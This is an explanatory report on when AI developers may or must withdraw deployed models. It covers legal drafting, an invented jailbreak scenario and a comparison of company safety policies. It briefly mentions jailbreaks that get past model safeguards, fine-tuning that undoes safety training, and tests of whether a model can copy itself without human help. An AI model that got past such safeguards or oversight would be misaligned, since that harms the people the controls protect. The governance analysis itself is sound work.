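# When an AI developer may withdraw a deployed model and when it must

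## Withdrawal, permission and duty: how to read a rule

An AI model is deployed once people outside its development team can use it, whether through an app such as ChatGPT, through an interface for programmers, or by downloading its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Developers test models before deployment, but the tests miss some problems. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why a danger may surface only later. Some risks appear only once a model is exposed to other systems and to people who attack it. Others arise because users find ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. The developer then has to decide whether to leave the model in use, restrict it or withdraw it, which means ending or suspending access to it.

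Rules about withdrawing a model appear in statutes, customer contracts and safety policies, which are the documents in which developers publish how they will handle severe risks from their models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in late 2023. More than a dozen companies now have such a policy, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some rules permit a withdrawal and others require one, and looking for the word "must" is not enough to tell them apart.

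### The forms a withdrawal can take

The mildest form of withdrawal keeps the model running but cuts off some of its users. A developer can block particular accounts, or it can serve only customers on an approved list, which O'Brien and colleagues call allowlisting. Allowlisting suits an emergency because a hospital can keep its access while the general public loses it. The same toolkit includes measures that don't cut anyone off, such as capping prompts per hour, filtering outputs, banning high-stakes uses and limiting the model's access to the web. A developer can satisfy a rule that calls for "restrictions" with any of these measures, and most users may hardly notice.

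A rollback replaces the deployed model with an earlier version. This keeps the service running if the earlier version lacks the fault. If nobody can tell whether that version has the fault, O'Brien and colleagues allow for pulling one or more previous versions along with the current one.

In a suspension, the developer cuts off access to a model but intends to restore it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a recent example. DW reported its return about three weeks after a US government order of June 12, 2026. Retirement is a planned and lasting end to access, usually because a newer model has replaced the old one, and it need not involve any danger. A developer can also go further and destroy a model together with its data.

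In product law, a recall is the legal process by which a seller repairs, replaces, refunds or takes back an unsafe product that customers already own. The word fits a hosted model badly, because the customer has nothing to send back and the provider only changes what its own servers run, but people use it anyway. O'Brien and colleagues recount a 2023 US Senate hearing at which the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed ways to "recall" dangerous models, meaning to remove them from the market.

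All of this depends on the developer controlling the machines that run the model. Once it has published the weights, anyone may hold a copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The developer can close its download page, but copies on other sites and private computers keep working. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, produced the framework together. If a published model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, the framework moves the response to the wider ecosystem, where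 developers can still share early warnings and watch the modified versions that people host in public.

A developer therefore needs to decide whether to withhold a model's weights before it releases them for download. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, broader access followed, and the full weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete. A suspension would still have worked at any time before that release.

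Declining to release a model is different from withdrawing one. A company that holds a model back interrupts nobody's work and needs no fallback for customers who depend on it. Headlines and rules both make this difference unclear. When OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described the decision correctly. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, used "pulls", which suggests the model was already available. Tse and colleagues prescribe "suspension of release" for models in their highest risk zone, which means postponing a launch. Anyone who finds "suspend" in a policy should check whether it applies to deployed models.

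### What a permission adds

Drafters of Canadian statutes, following Department of Justice Canada's *Expressing Permission, Powers or Rights*, use "may" to let people do things that they would otherwise have no permission or power to do. A company that runs a model on its own servers rarely needs such a rule to withdraw it, since it can stop offering the product much as a shop can stop stocking a brand. Waddington (2025) makes the general point in *Issues with the use and coding of "may" in Commonwealth legislation* that people under the common law are already free to do whatever no law forbids, so a permissive "may" has legal effect only as an exception to some duty or prohibition.

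For a developer, that duty usually comes from its contracts. If it has promised customers a service, a clause in the terms of use saying "we may suspend the service" releases it from that promise, which is why O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write such clauses before they need them. The same words in a safety policy don't release the company from any obligation.

Permissive clauses can still matter inside the company. Suppose a policy provides that the head of security may suspend a model. The head of security then knows they can act without waiting for the chief executive. If the alarm proves false and the outage has cost ten million dollars, nobody can fairly complain that they exceeded their authority. Toyota gave its assembly workers this kind of protection with the Andon cord, which any operator on the line could pull to pause production. O'Brien and colleagues offer it as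 a model for AI companies, along with Amazon's practice of letting support agents pull a product from sale after reports of defects. A permissive clause that refers only to "the company" gives individual employees very little of this authority or protection.

A public authority starts from the opposite position. In a 1995 English case about Somerset County Council, Mr Justice Laws said that individuals may do anything the law does not prohibit, whereas every action of a public body "must be justified by positive law". Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source"* (2013) contrasts that view with the work of Bruce Harris, a law professor who argues that governments have a source of authority besides statute and the Crown's inherited powers. An order to take a company's product off the market would be hard to defend on Harris's argument, because it restricts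 the company's freedom. In the United States, Adler (2024) reads the Supreme Court's recent decisions as depending on whether Congress ever delegated the power that an agency wants to use. So when a statute provides that a regulator "may order the suspension of a model", the "may" gives the regulator a power it did not have before.

A rule that uses the word "may" can also create a duty indirectly. Waddington gives the example of an inspector who may exempt a farmer from an import ban. The inspector's choice changes what the farmer must or may do. Lawyers call such a provision potestative. A regulator's power to order a suspension has the same structure. The company is free to choose until the regulator issues the order, and then it must comply.

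### Seven questions to put to any rule

1. What is the trigger, the fact or finding that brings the rule into play?
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred? It could be a named officer, a committee, a regulator or a piece of software.
3. Is the verb "may" or "must"? Canadian drafters now ordinarily write "must" for obligations, under Department of Justice Canada's *Expressing Obligations and Prohibitions*. Older texts and many American ones have "shall".
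4. Which remedies count? If a new output filter satisfies the rule, the rule does not require a withdrawal.
5. By when must the remedy be in place, and what starts the clock?
6. Who can waive the rule in a particular case, or rewrite it?
7. What follows a breach, and who is entitled to complain of one?

A fixed trigger, or bright line, describes a fact so exactly that two strangers with the same evidence would agree on whether it had occurred, as with "five successful attempts out of ten". An open standard, such as "unacceptable risk", requires a judgment. Most wording falls somewhere between the two. Waddington puts "reasonable" at one end of the scale and mathematical expressions at the other, and notes that even "vehicle" is a little vague.

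Safety policies typically use triggers from both halves of that scale, in sequence. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the practice, a capability threshold identifies a dangerous ability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it gets closer assessment and stronger safeguards. A second threshold determines whether the model is then safe enough to deploy, and companies phrase it in terms such as safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. To apply it, a company has to combine estimates of what the model can do, how well the safeguards will probably hold, and how well society could absorb the harm, and careful people can disagree about each estimate.

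In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sort a policy's provisions by strength, from those that merely allow an action, through those that encourage or request it, to those that demand it. They found no demands in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, largely because the chief executive could override the safety advisers. They count a provision as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they stress that the policy is physically just a PDF file. Few written rules would pass that test, since people can disobey statutes too. But the method does separate how firmly a rule is worded from whether somebody has the authority to waive it, which readers often confuse.

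Waddington reports that drafters in the Commonwealth tradition avoid using "must" without a consequence for breach. They either state the consequence in the text or check that the general law supplies one. A company's own policy often has neither, in which case the likely penalty for breaching it is embarrassment.

### When "must" leaves a choice and "may" does not

The sentence "If we determine that the risk is unacceptable, we must take measures as appropriate" is worded as a duty, but it applies only if the company itself determines that the risk is unacceptable, and it lets the company choose the measures. Even with "promptly" added, the company would have some say over the timing.

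Courts have found discretion in stronger words than these. A Colorado statute said that police officers "shall arrest" anyone they had probable cause to believe had violated a restraining order, or seek a warrant if an arrest was impractical. In June 1999 Jessica Gonzales called the Castle Rock police repeatedly over several hours because her estranged husband had taken their three daughters in violation of such an order. Officers kept telling her to wait, and he killed the children. Gonzales sued, and in 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against her (FindLaw reproduces the opinion). Seven justices held that Colorado had not truly made enforcement mandatory. They reasoned that police discretion had long coexisted with statutes worded like this one, and that Gonzales could not specify whether the law required an arrest, a warrant or just "every reasonable means". They added that even a real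 mandate would not necessarily have entitled her to its enforcement.

Justice Stevens dissented, pointing to states whose courts had read domestic violence arrest laws more literally. The majority also relied heavily on the habits of American policing, so a court might well read a statute about AI models differently. But the "shall" in such a statute would still be easier to escape if the drafter listed several alternative remedies and gave no one a right to insist on any of them.

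The opposite mistake is to read "may" as freedom to do nothing. *Julius v Lord Bishop of Oxford and Another* (1880) concerned a statute that made it "lawful" for a bishop to open an inquiry into a clergyman when someone complained. The House of Lords held that these words gave the bishop a power but not a duty. Lord Cairns added, however, that the purpose of a power, or the position of the people it is meant to benefit, "may couple the power with a duty". Department of Justice Canada cites a similar warning from the legal scholar Ruth Sullivan, who found many cases in which courts inferred a duty once all the conditions for using a power were met.

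Those cases concern people who hold powers under statute. A company is more likely to face financial pressure. Suppose a developer's policy provides that it "may" suspend a dangerous model, and the country it operates in fines developers for leaving a known severe risk in place. If suspension is the only measure that would work in time, the developer must either suspend the model or pay the fine. A large enough fine would in practice force it to make a withdrawal that its policy only permits, though a fine smaller than a weekend's revenue would still leave it a choice.

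### One Friday evening under four clauses

Larkspur is an invented company. It serves a model called L4 through an app and a programming interface, and it keeps the previous model, L3, in reserve. A hospital network uses L4 overnight to summarise patients' notes.

At 6:40 p.m. on a Friday an outside researcher emails Larkspur a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past L4's safeguards, and says that it makes the model write working attack code for water-treatment plants. The engineer on call tries it ten times and by 8:00 p.m. has seven successes. The Chief Safety Officer is on a flight that lands at noon on Saturday. At 11:05 p.m. a stranger who has hit on the same prompt posts it on a public forum. (The timing is realistic. The government letter about Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*,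 and the concern behind it was a possible jailbreak, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* relates.)

Suppose that Larkspur's policy contains one of these four clauses.

- Clause A: "The company may restrict, suspend or withdraw a model whenever it believes that the model poses a risk."
- Clause B: "If the Chief Safety Officer determines that a model's safeguards no longer keep severe risk acceptably low, the company must promptly take appropriate measures."
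- Clause C: "If staff reproduce a jailbreak in at least five of ten attempts, and it yields material on the prohibited list, the officer on call must within four hours either suspend the model for everyone outside the critical-services list or roll it back to a version that resists the same jailbreak. Only the board may waive this duty, in writing. The company must report a missed deadline to the regulator, which may fine it."
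- Clause D: "When the monitor records twenty prohibited responses from three or more accounts within one hour, the system cuts off all access to the model. Two named officers must sign a review before access returns."

The seven questions get these answers:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A belief that there is a risk | Risk no longer "acceptably low" | Five successes in ten, listed material | Twenty responses, three accounts, one hour |
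| Who decides | "The company" | Chief Safety Officer | Staff who run the test | Software |
| Verb | May | Must | Must | None needed |
| Remedies | Any or none | Whatever is "appropriate" | Suspension with exceptions, or rollback | Full cut-off |
| Deadline | None | "Promptly" | Four hours | Immediate |
| Waiver | Nothing to waive | Not stated | Board, in writing | Not stated |
| Breach | Impossible | No stated consequence | Report and possible fine | No stated consequence |

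Under clause A, the engineer phones the duty manager at eight on a Friday night. The manager does not know whether "the company" includes a duty manager at that hour. The manager could shut L4 down, ask for a quick filter, or leave a message for Monday, and any of these would comply with the clause. The manager's obligations do not change when the prompt appears on the forum.

Clause B sounds much stricter, but it requires nothing of the company that night. The duty begins only when the Chief Safety Officer makes a determination, and the officer is on a flight. After landing, the officer can ask for more tests before reaching a view, and can then decide that a filter is the appropriate measure. L4 could run all weekend without a breach of the clause. The clause does make one person responsible, so an investigator could later ask what that person knew and when. Naming a deputy to act in the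 officer's absence would have closed the most obvious gap.

Under clause C, the seventh success at 8:00 p.m. requires Larkspur to act by midnight, as long as attack code is on the prohibited list. The officer on call would like to roll back to L3, but the jailbreak works there too, in six attempts out of ten, so that remedy is unavailable. Larkspur must therefore withdraw L4 for everyone except the hospital and the other listed customers. The clause still has two weaknesses. The officer may lawfully wait until 11:59, almost an hour after the prompt became public. The clause also doesn't require anyone to run the ten attempts, so if an engineer had stopped after four, the company would have had no duty to withdraw L4.

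Clause D is fully automatic, and it takes effect later than a prompt officer would act under clause C. At 8:00 p.m. the monitor has recorded prohibited responses from two accounts, the researcher's and the engineer's, but the clause requires three. After the forum post the numbers climb, and at 11:20 p.m. the system cuts off every user, including the hospital, without anyone deciding to do so. A class of students testing the model's limits could have triggered the same shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure moves too fast for people to respond and the threshold is clear, but they also want a manual route for whatever the thresholds miss. Larkspur's clause has no manual route. It still relies on plenty of human judgment, which Larkspur's staff exercised months earlier when they chose the number twenty and decided what the monitor would count.

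If Larkspur had published L4's weights, none of the four clauses would have had much effect. The company could have cleared its own servers by midnight and closed the download page, but people who had already downloaded the model could have kept using it. They would not have needed the researcher's prompt, because, as Tse and colleagues note, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training.

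## What developers' safety policies say about models already in use

Most of the firm commitments in safety policies concern unreleased models, which the developer promises to hold back until its safeguards are good enough. The policies say less about what happens when a model that thousands of businesses already use proves more dangerous than the tests suggested. Anthropic's policy is the most instructive because the company has changed its answer twice in nine published versions. In 2023 it promised to stop supplying such a model to new customers. From October 2024 it had to replace the model with a weaker one if no milder measure would control the risk. It dropped that duty in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, contains no substitute.

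### Anthropic in 2023: no new customers

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no significant risk of catastrophe. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a listed set of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and copy itself without human help. Each level required its own safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying new models whenever it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

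One paragraph dealt with deployed models. It applied if Anthropic discovered that its earlier tests had failed to bring out everything a deployed model could do, and that the model could in fact pass the tests for the next level. The company then had to do four things:

- halt further deployment to new customers;
- check existing uses for risks serious enough to count as a safety emergency;
- if it found an emergency, work rapidly to add the minimum safeguards that would let existing customers carry on responsibly;
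- keep the affected customers informed and supported.

None of these steps took the model away from anyone who already had it. Anthropic wrote that "de-deployment should not be necessary in the majority of deployment cases" because its tests included a safety margin. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of how much computing power an equally able model would have needed without improved training methods. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of ability that worried it. A model that came close to triggering the tests was therefore supposed to be still some distance below that level. The argument is weaker for a model whose abilities the testers have already underestimated, because nobody knows how much of the margin is left.

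Anthropic separately promised that if it learned of a jailbreak in an ASL-3 model that enabled catastrophic harm, it would promptly fix the weakness or limit its effects, for example within half the time that the harm would realistically take to come about. If an attacker needed ten days to turn a jailbreak into a weapon, Anthropic would have five days to respond. The company gave this figure only as an example, and somebody would have to estimate the ten days. Anthropic also promised to prepare and test a way to restrict access to such models in an extreme emergency that it could not otherwise mitigate, which would allow it to suspend a model but did not oblige it to do so.

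Version 1.0 also required that contracts with companies reselling access to Claude bind them to the same or similar safety measures. This matters for any withdrawal, because a withdrawn model would stay in use if a reseller kept serving it.

### October 2024 to February 2026: a duty to replace the model

Version 2.0 introduced the strongest rule on deployed models that Anthropic has had. It stands in section 6.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, and the wording was still there in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect the following May. The rule began to operate once the company determined that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and that it could not put them in place immediately. The steps ran in this order:

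1. Anthropic "will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". This was compulsory, though without a deadline in hours or days.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, "may approve" interim measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. This was optional. They could block some responses, hand requests in one subject to a less capable model, or make the automated monitoring more sensitive.
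3. The two of them had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose Anthropic's directors. They did not need either body's approval.
4. If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic "will de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold. This was compulsory.
5. Once the company could meet the ASL-3 standard, it "may" deploy the model again.

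The fourth step required the developer to withdraw the model. Any model that was weak enough could replace it, not only an earlier version of the same model. The developer would usually have rolled back to an older model, since the older models were weaker.

Suppose Anthropic had learned in 2025 that a deployed model could take an undergraduate chemist most of the way to a nerve agent, and that its ASL-3 filters would not be ready for another month. The two officers could have left the model up and blocked every answer about organophosphorus chemistry. If testers had broken that block, the officers could have tried a wider one. The company had to withdraw the model only once the officers accepted that no such measure would work, and the policy named nobody else who could reach that conclusion. Anthropic expected this to be rare. It also committed to choosing, among measures that were safe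 enough, the one that changed customers' experience least.

Two other provisions made the duty harder to avoid. Anthropic tested existing models as well as new ones, and if it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The company also had to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year and restrict deployment if it could not justify them, so a filter that had become less effective since launch could in principle have triggered section 6.2.

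Over these versions, the policy came to require stronger action on deployed models, but under less specific conditions. In 2023 the rule for deployed models depended on tests specified in advance, and it led only to a halt on new customers. Version 2.0 could lead to a withdrawal, but Anthropic had replaced the prespecified tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger too early. Its experience in the first year also contributed to the change. In a review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, lengthened the testing interval to six months and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

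### Version 3: a report and a determination

Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Until then, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In the new version, Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations.

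The company had never given up its freedom to change course. Version 1.0 allowed a "substantial loosening" of the restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was building AI recklessly enough to threaten imminent catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post whose writer separates their views from Anthropic's, says the same of the earlier versions in general, but concedes that readers could easily have taken them for a binding promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, argues that a company does better to be candid about such limits than to make commitments it will not keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

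One row of Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that the model does not make its users, or anyone who steals it, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. If a jailbreak defeated the filters, Anthropic would have fallen short of its own expectation, but the row does not specify any action to take on the model.

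Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must describe the threats, the evidence about what each model can do, the safeguards and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. The company must therefore review models already in use at least twice a year.

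However, the reviews follow a set schedule. Anthropic also promises analyses between reports, but only when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model or finds that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. New evidence that an existing public model is more dangerous than previously thought does not require such an analysis, so it could go unreviewed for months until the next report unless someone chose to act sooner.

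Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. They inform the board and the Trust after approving the report.

The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. For instance, if a rival has already released a model that gives the same help with pathogens, withdrawing Claude might protect hardly anyone. If the company also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must compare rivals' abilities and safeguards and set out any benefits of keeping the existing models in service.

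This reverses Anthropic's 2023 position. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's safety level because of what other companies' language models could do, reasoning that a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make the same risk acceptable in its own. Under version 3.4, a comparison with other companies' models can support a decision to keep a model in use, provided that two more bodies agree.

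### Whether version 3.4 still obliges a withdrawal

No clause in version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to withdraw a deployed model. Three provisions come near enough to mislead a quick reader.

Anthropic must keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore weaken a filter and still comply if it discloses the change, although it also says it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

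Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and when a report proves true the company will take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". In a serious enough case, that might well mean withdrawing a model, but the company decides what is proportionate. It must promptly tell the board about a breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

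The remaining provision is a set of commitments, in an appendix, that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, roughly meaning those that can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
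- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can.
- If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result. It does not promise any delay.

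Version 3.4 still requires the promised delays once their conditions hold. But the conditions do not cover a close race against competitors with weak safeguards, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. Anthropic also has to judge its rivals' secret work from outside, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

It is also doubtful that a promise to "delay deployment" covers a model that customers are already using, because a company delays something it has not yet done. An employee arguing for a withdrawal could reply that deployment continues as long as the company serves the model, and the purpose of the appendix would support that reading. The wording "delay or suspend" would settle the matter.

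Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2, 2026) added the provision most often relevant to a deployed model, under which the company may pause where the appendix does not apply. In version 3.4, the wording is that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in such cases to make its models safer. "Pausing" fits a deployed model much better than "delay" does, but Anthropic commits only to considering a pause.

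Anthropic presented the sentence as a clarification, not a new restraint. It said that readers had found the February text unclear and that the revision confirmed the company had always been free to pause whenever it thought fit, and still was. The sentence therefore adds nothing to what the company could already do, and because it refers only to "we", it gives no individual employee the authority to order a pause.

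Anthropic has since used this freedom on new models. On November 30, 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause did not withdraw any deployed model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced further voluntary steps, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That statement is broad enough to cover deployed models, but it depends entirely on what the company believes, and it appears in an essay by the chief executive.

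Earlier that month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Under version 3.4, every deployed model could stay in use even if the highest capability threshold were crossed, though readers might take such a headline to mean that the company must now take models down. Crossing that threshold leads to more demanding plans, outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and the commitments about competitors.

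The power to amend the policy matters as much as any of these clauses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give the public advance notice. If the company restored the duty to replace a dangerous model, a board majority could remove it the same week it took effect.

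### OpenAI: a gate at release and a plan for incidents

OpenAI divides the subject among several documents. Its release rule is in the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards against those risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

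A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that the group reviews the evidence, assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Coggins and colleagues found no true demands in the document because leadership can reject the group's advice.

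The Preparedness Framework was still in use in 2026. In a separate compliance document published that May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's response addressed how fast to develop its models and how closely to monitor them.

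It is unclear whether the release rule covers a model already in use. Suppose OpenAI rates a model below High at launch, and six months later customers connect it to new tools that take it over the threshold. "We do not deploy" could mean that the company must stop serving the model, since it supplies the model afresh with every answer. The more natural reading is that deployment happened at launch and the rule governed that decision. The procedure supports this reading, because the advisory group's recommendation concerns whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Either way, the rule sets no deadline and does not mention taking a model down. Adding "or continue to make available" after "deploy" would remove most of the doubt.

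OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, deals more directly with live models. It describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from models it has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, in line with Californian and European requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework relies on an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Automated monitoring, an employee or a user can flag an incident, and a response team then works out its cause and scope and takes "containment actions".

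Containment could mean closing one account, adding a filter or withdrawing the model from everybody. The term leaves the choice to the response team, which is sensible because the team cannot know in advance what it will face. Because the term is so broad, an outsider could not prove a breach by showing that the model had stayed online. OpenAI reviews this framework at least once every 12 months, and senior staff, including the general counsel and the heads of safety systems and information security, can propose changes.

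On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described its wider safety system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use inside the company, use by outsiders, incident response and disclosure. OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this figure applies to research jobs, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The same report describes an automatic rule for training, under which the system must stop a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. That rule applies to models in the laboratory, and neither measure is a promise about how quickly ChatGPT would go offline.

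### Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both credit METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with the idea behind these policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the policies of twelve companies and found that they commonly set conditions for halting a planned deployment. Conditions for ending a deployment already under way are much rarer. The policies that five other large developers published in 2025 show this difference, though they may have been revised since.

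Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a governance body within the company to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release. The February 2025 version also provided for reviewing the safety case after release, but its wording on safeguards at that stage was weaker, since the company "may" update them. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* barred the company from deploying a model that crossed a critical threshold unless it had appropriate safeguards. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, the company would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing one whose critical risk it could not reduce. The clearest commitments in these policies did not cover a model that met the conditions for release and later proved dangerous.

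Microsoft went further in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It committed to pause development and deployment if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, and to wait until its methods had caught up. The commitment is firm and not limited to launches, so it can fairly be read as covering a model already in use. Its main weakness is that Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient mitigation.

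xAI had the clearest rule about a running system. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 listed steps the company would take if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event. It would cut off the accounts involved. If it determined that leaving the system on would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe, it would temporarily shut down the whole system while it worked out a narrower response. Few policies set out both a targeted measure and a full suspension together. But xAI presented these steps as examples, and the word "unjustifiably" leaves room to conclude that the benefits of staying online outweigh the danger.

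The table groups the rules by what they require for a model already in use. "The company" means that the clause names no particular officer or body.

| Developer and text | Trigger | Verb | Who decides | Remedy for a deployed model | Who can amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Deployed model can pass the next level's tests | Will | The company | No new customers, review of existing uses, extra safeguards in an emergency | Board, after consulting the Trust |
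| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2026) | Needed safeguards are missing and interim measures fail | Will | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Replacement with a weaker model | Responsible Scaling Officer proposes to the board |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | None fixed for withdrawal | "Would strongly consider" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk carries the case | A pause, if the company chooses one | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves after consulting the Trust |
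| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | High capability without sufficiently reduced risk | "Do not deploy" | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | None named in the release rule | The company |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | A reported safety incident | Takes action | Response team | "Containment", of a kind the team selects | Senior leaders propose |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Review after release | May | The company | Updated safeguards | The company |
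| Amazon (2025) | Critical threshold crossed without safeguards | Will not deploy | The company | None named in the release rule | The company |
| Meta (2025) | High or critical risk | Will not release, or will stop development | The company | None named in the release rule | The company |
| Microsoft (2025) | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Will | The company | Pause in deployment, arguably including live models | The company |
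| xAI (2025) | Leaving the system on would unjustifiably raise the chance of catastrophe | Would | The company | Temporary full shutdown | The company |

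## What AI law requires and what it leaves to regulators

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York order a developer to take a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT offline when a specified event occurs. The AI Act goes furthest, requiring businesses to stop using certain products that appear dangerous and national authorities to act against unlawful ones. For general-purpose models, it leaves the decision on withdrawal to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but let them decide whether to withdraw a model.

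### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in EU law

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The company that develops either one and puts it on the market is its provider. The Act calls an organisation that uses a system in its work a deployer, so the term refers to the customer, not the developer.

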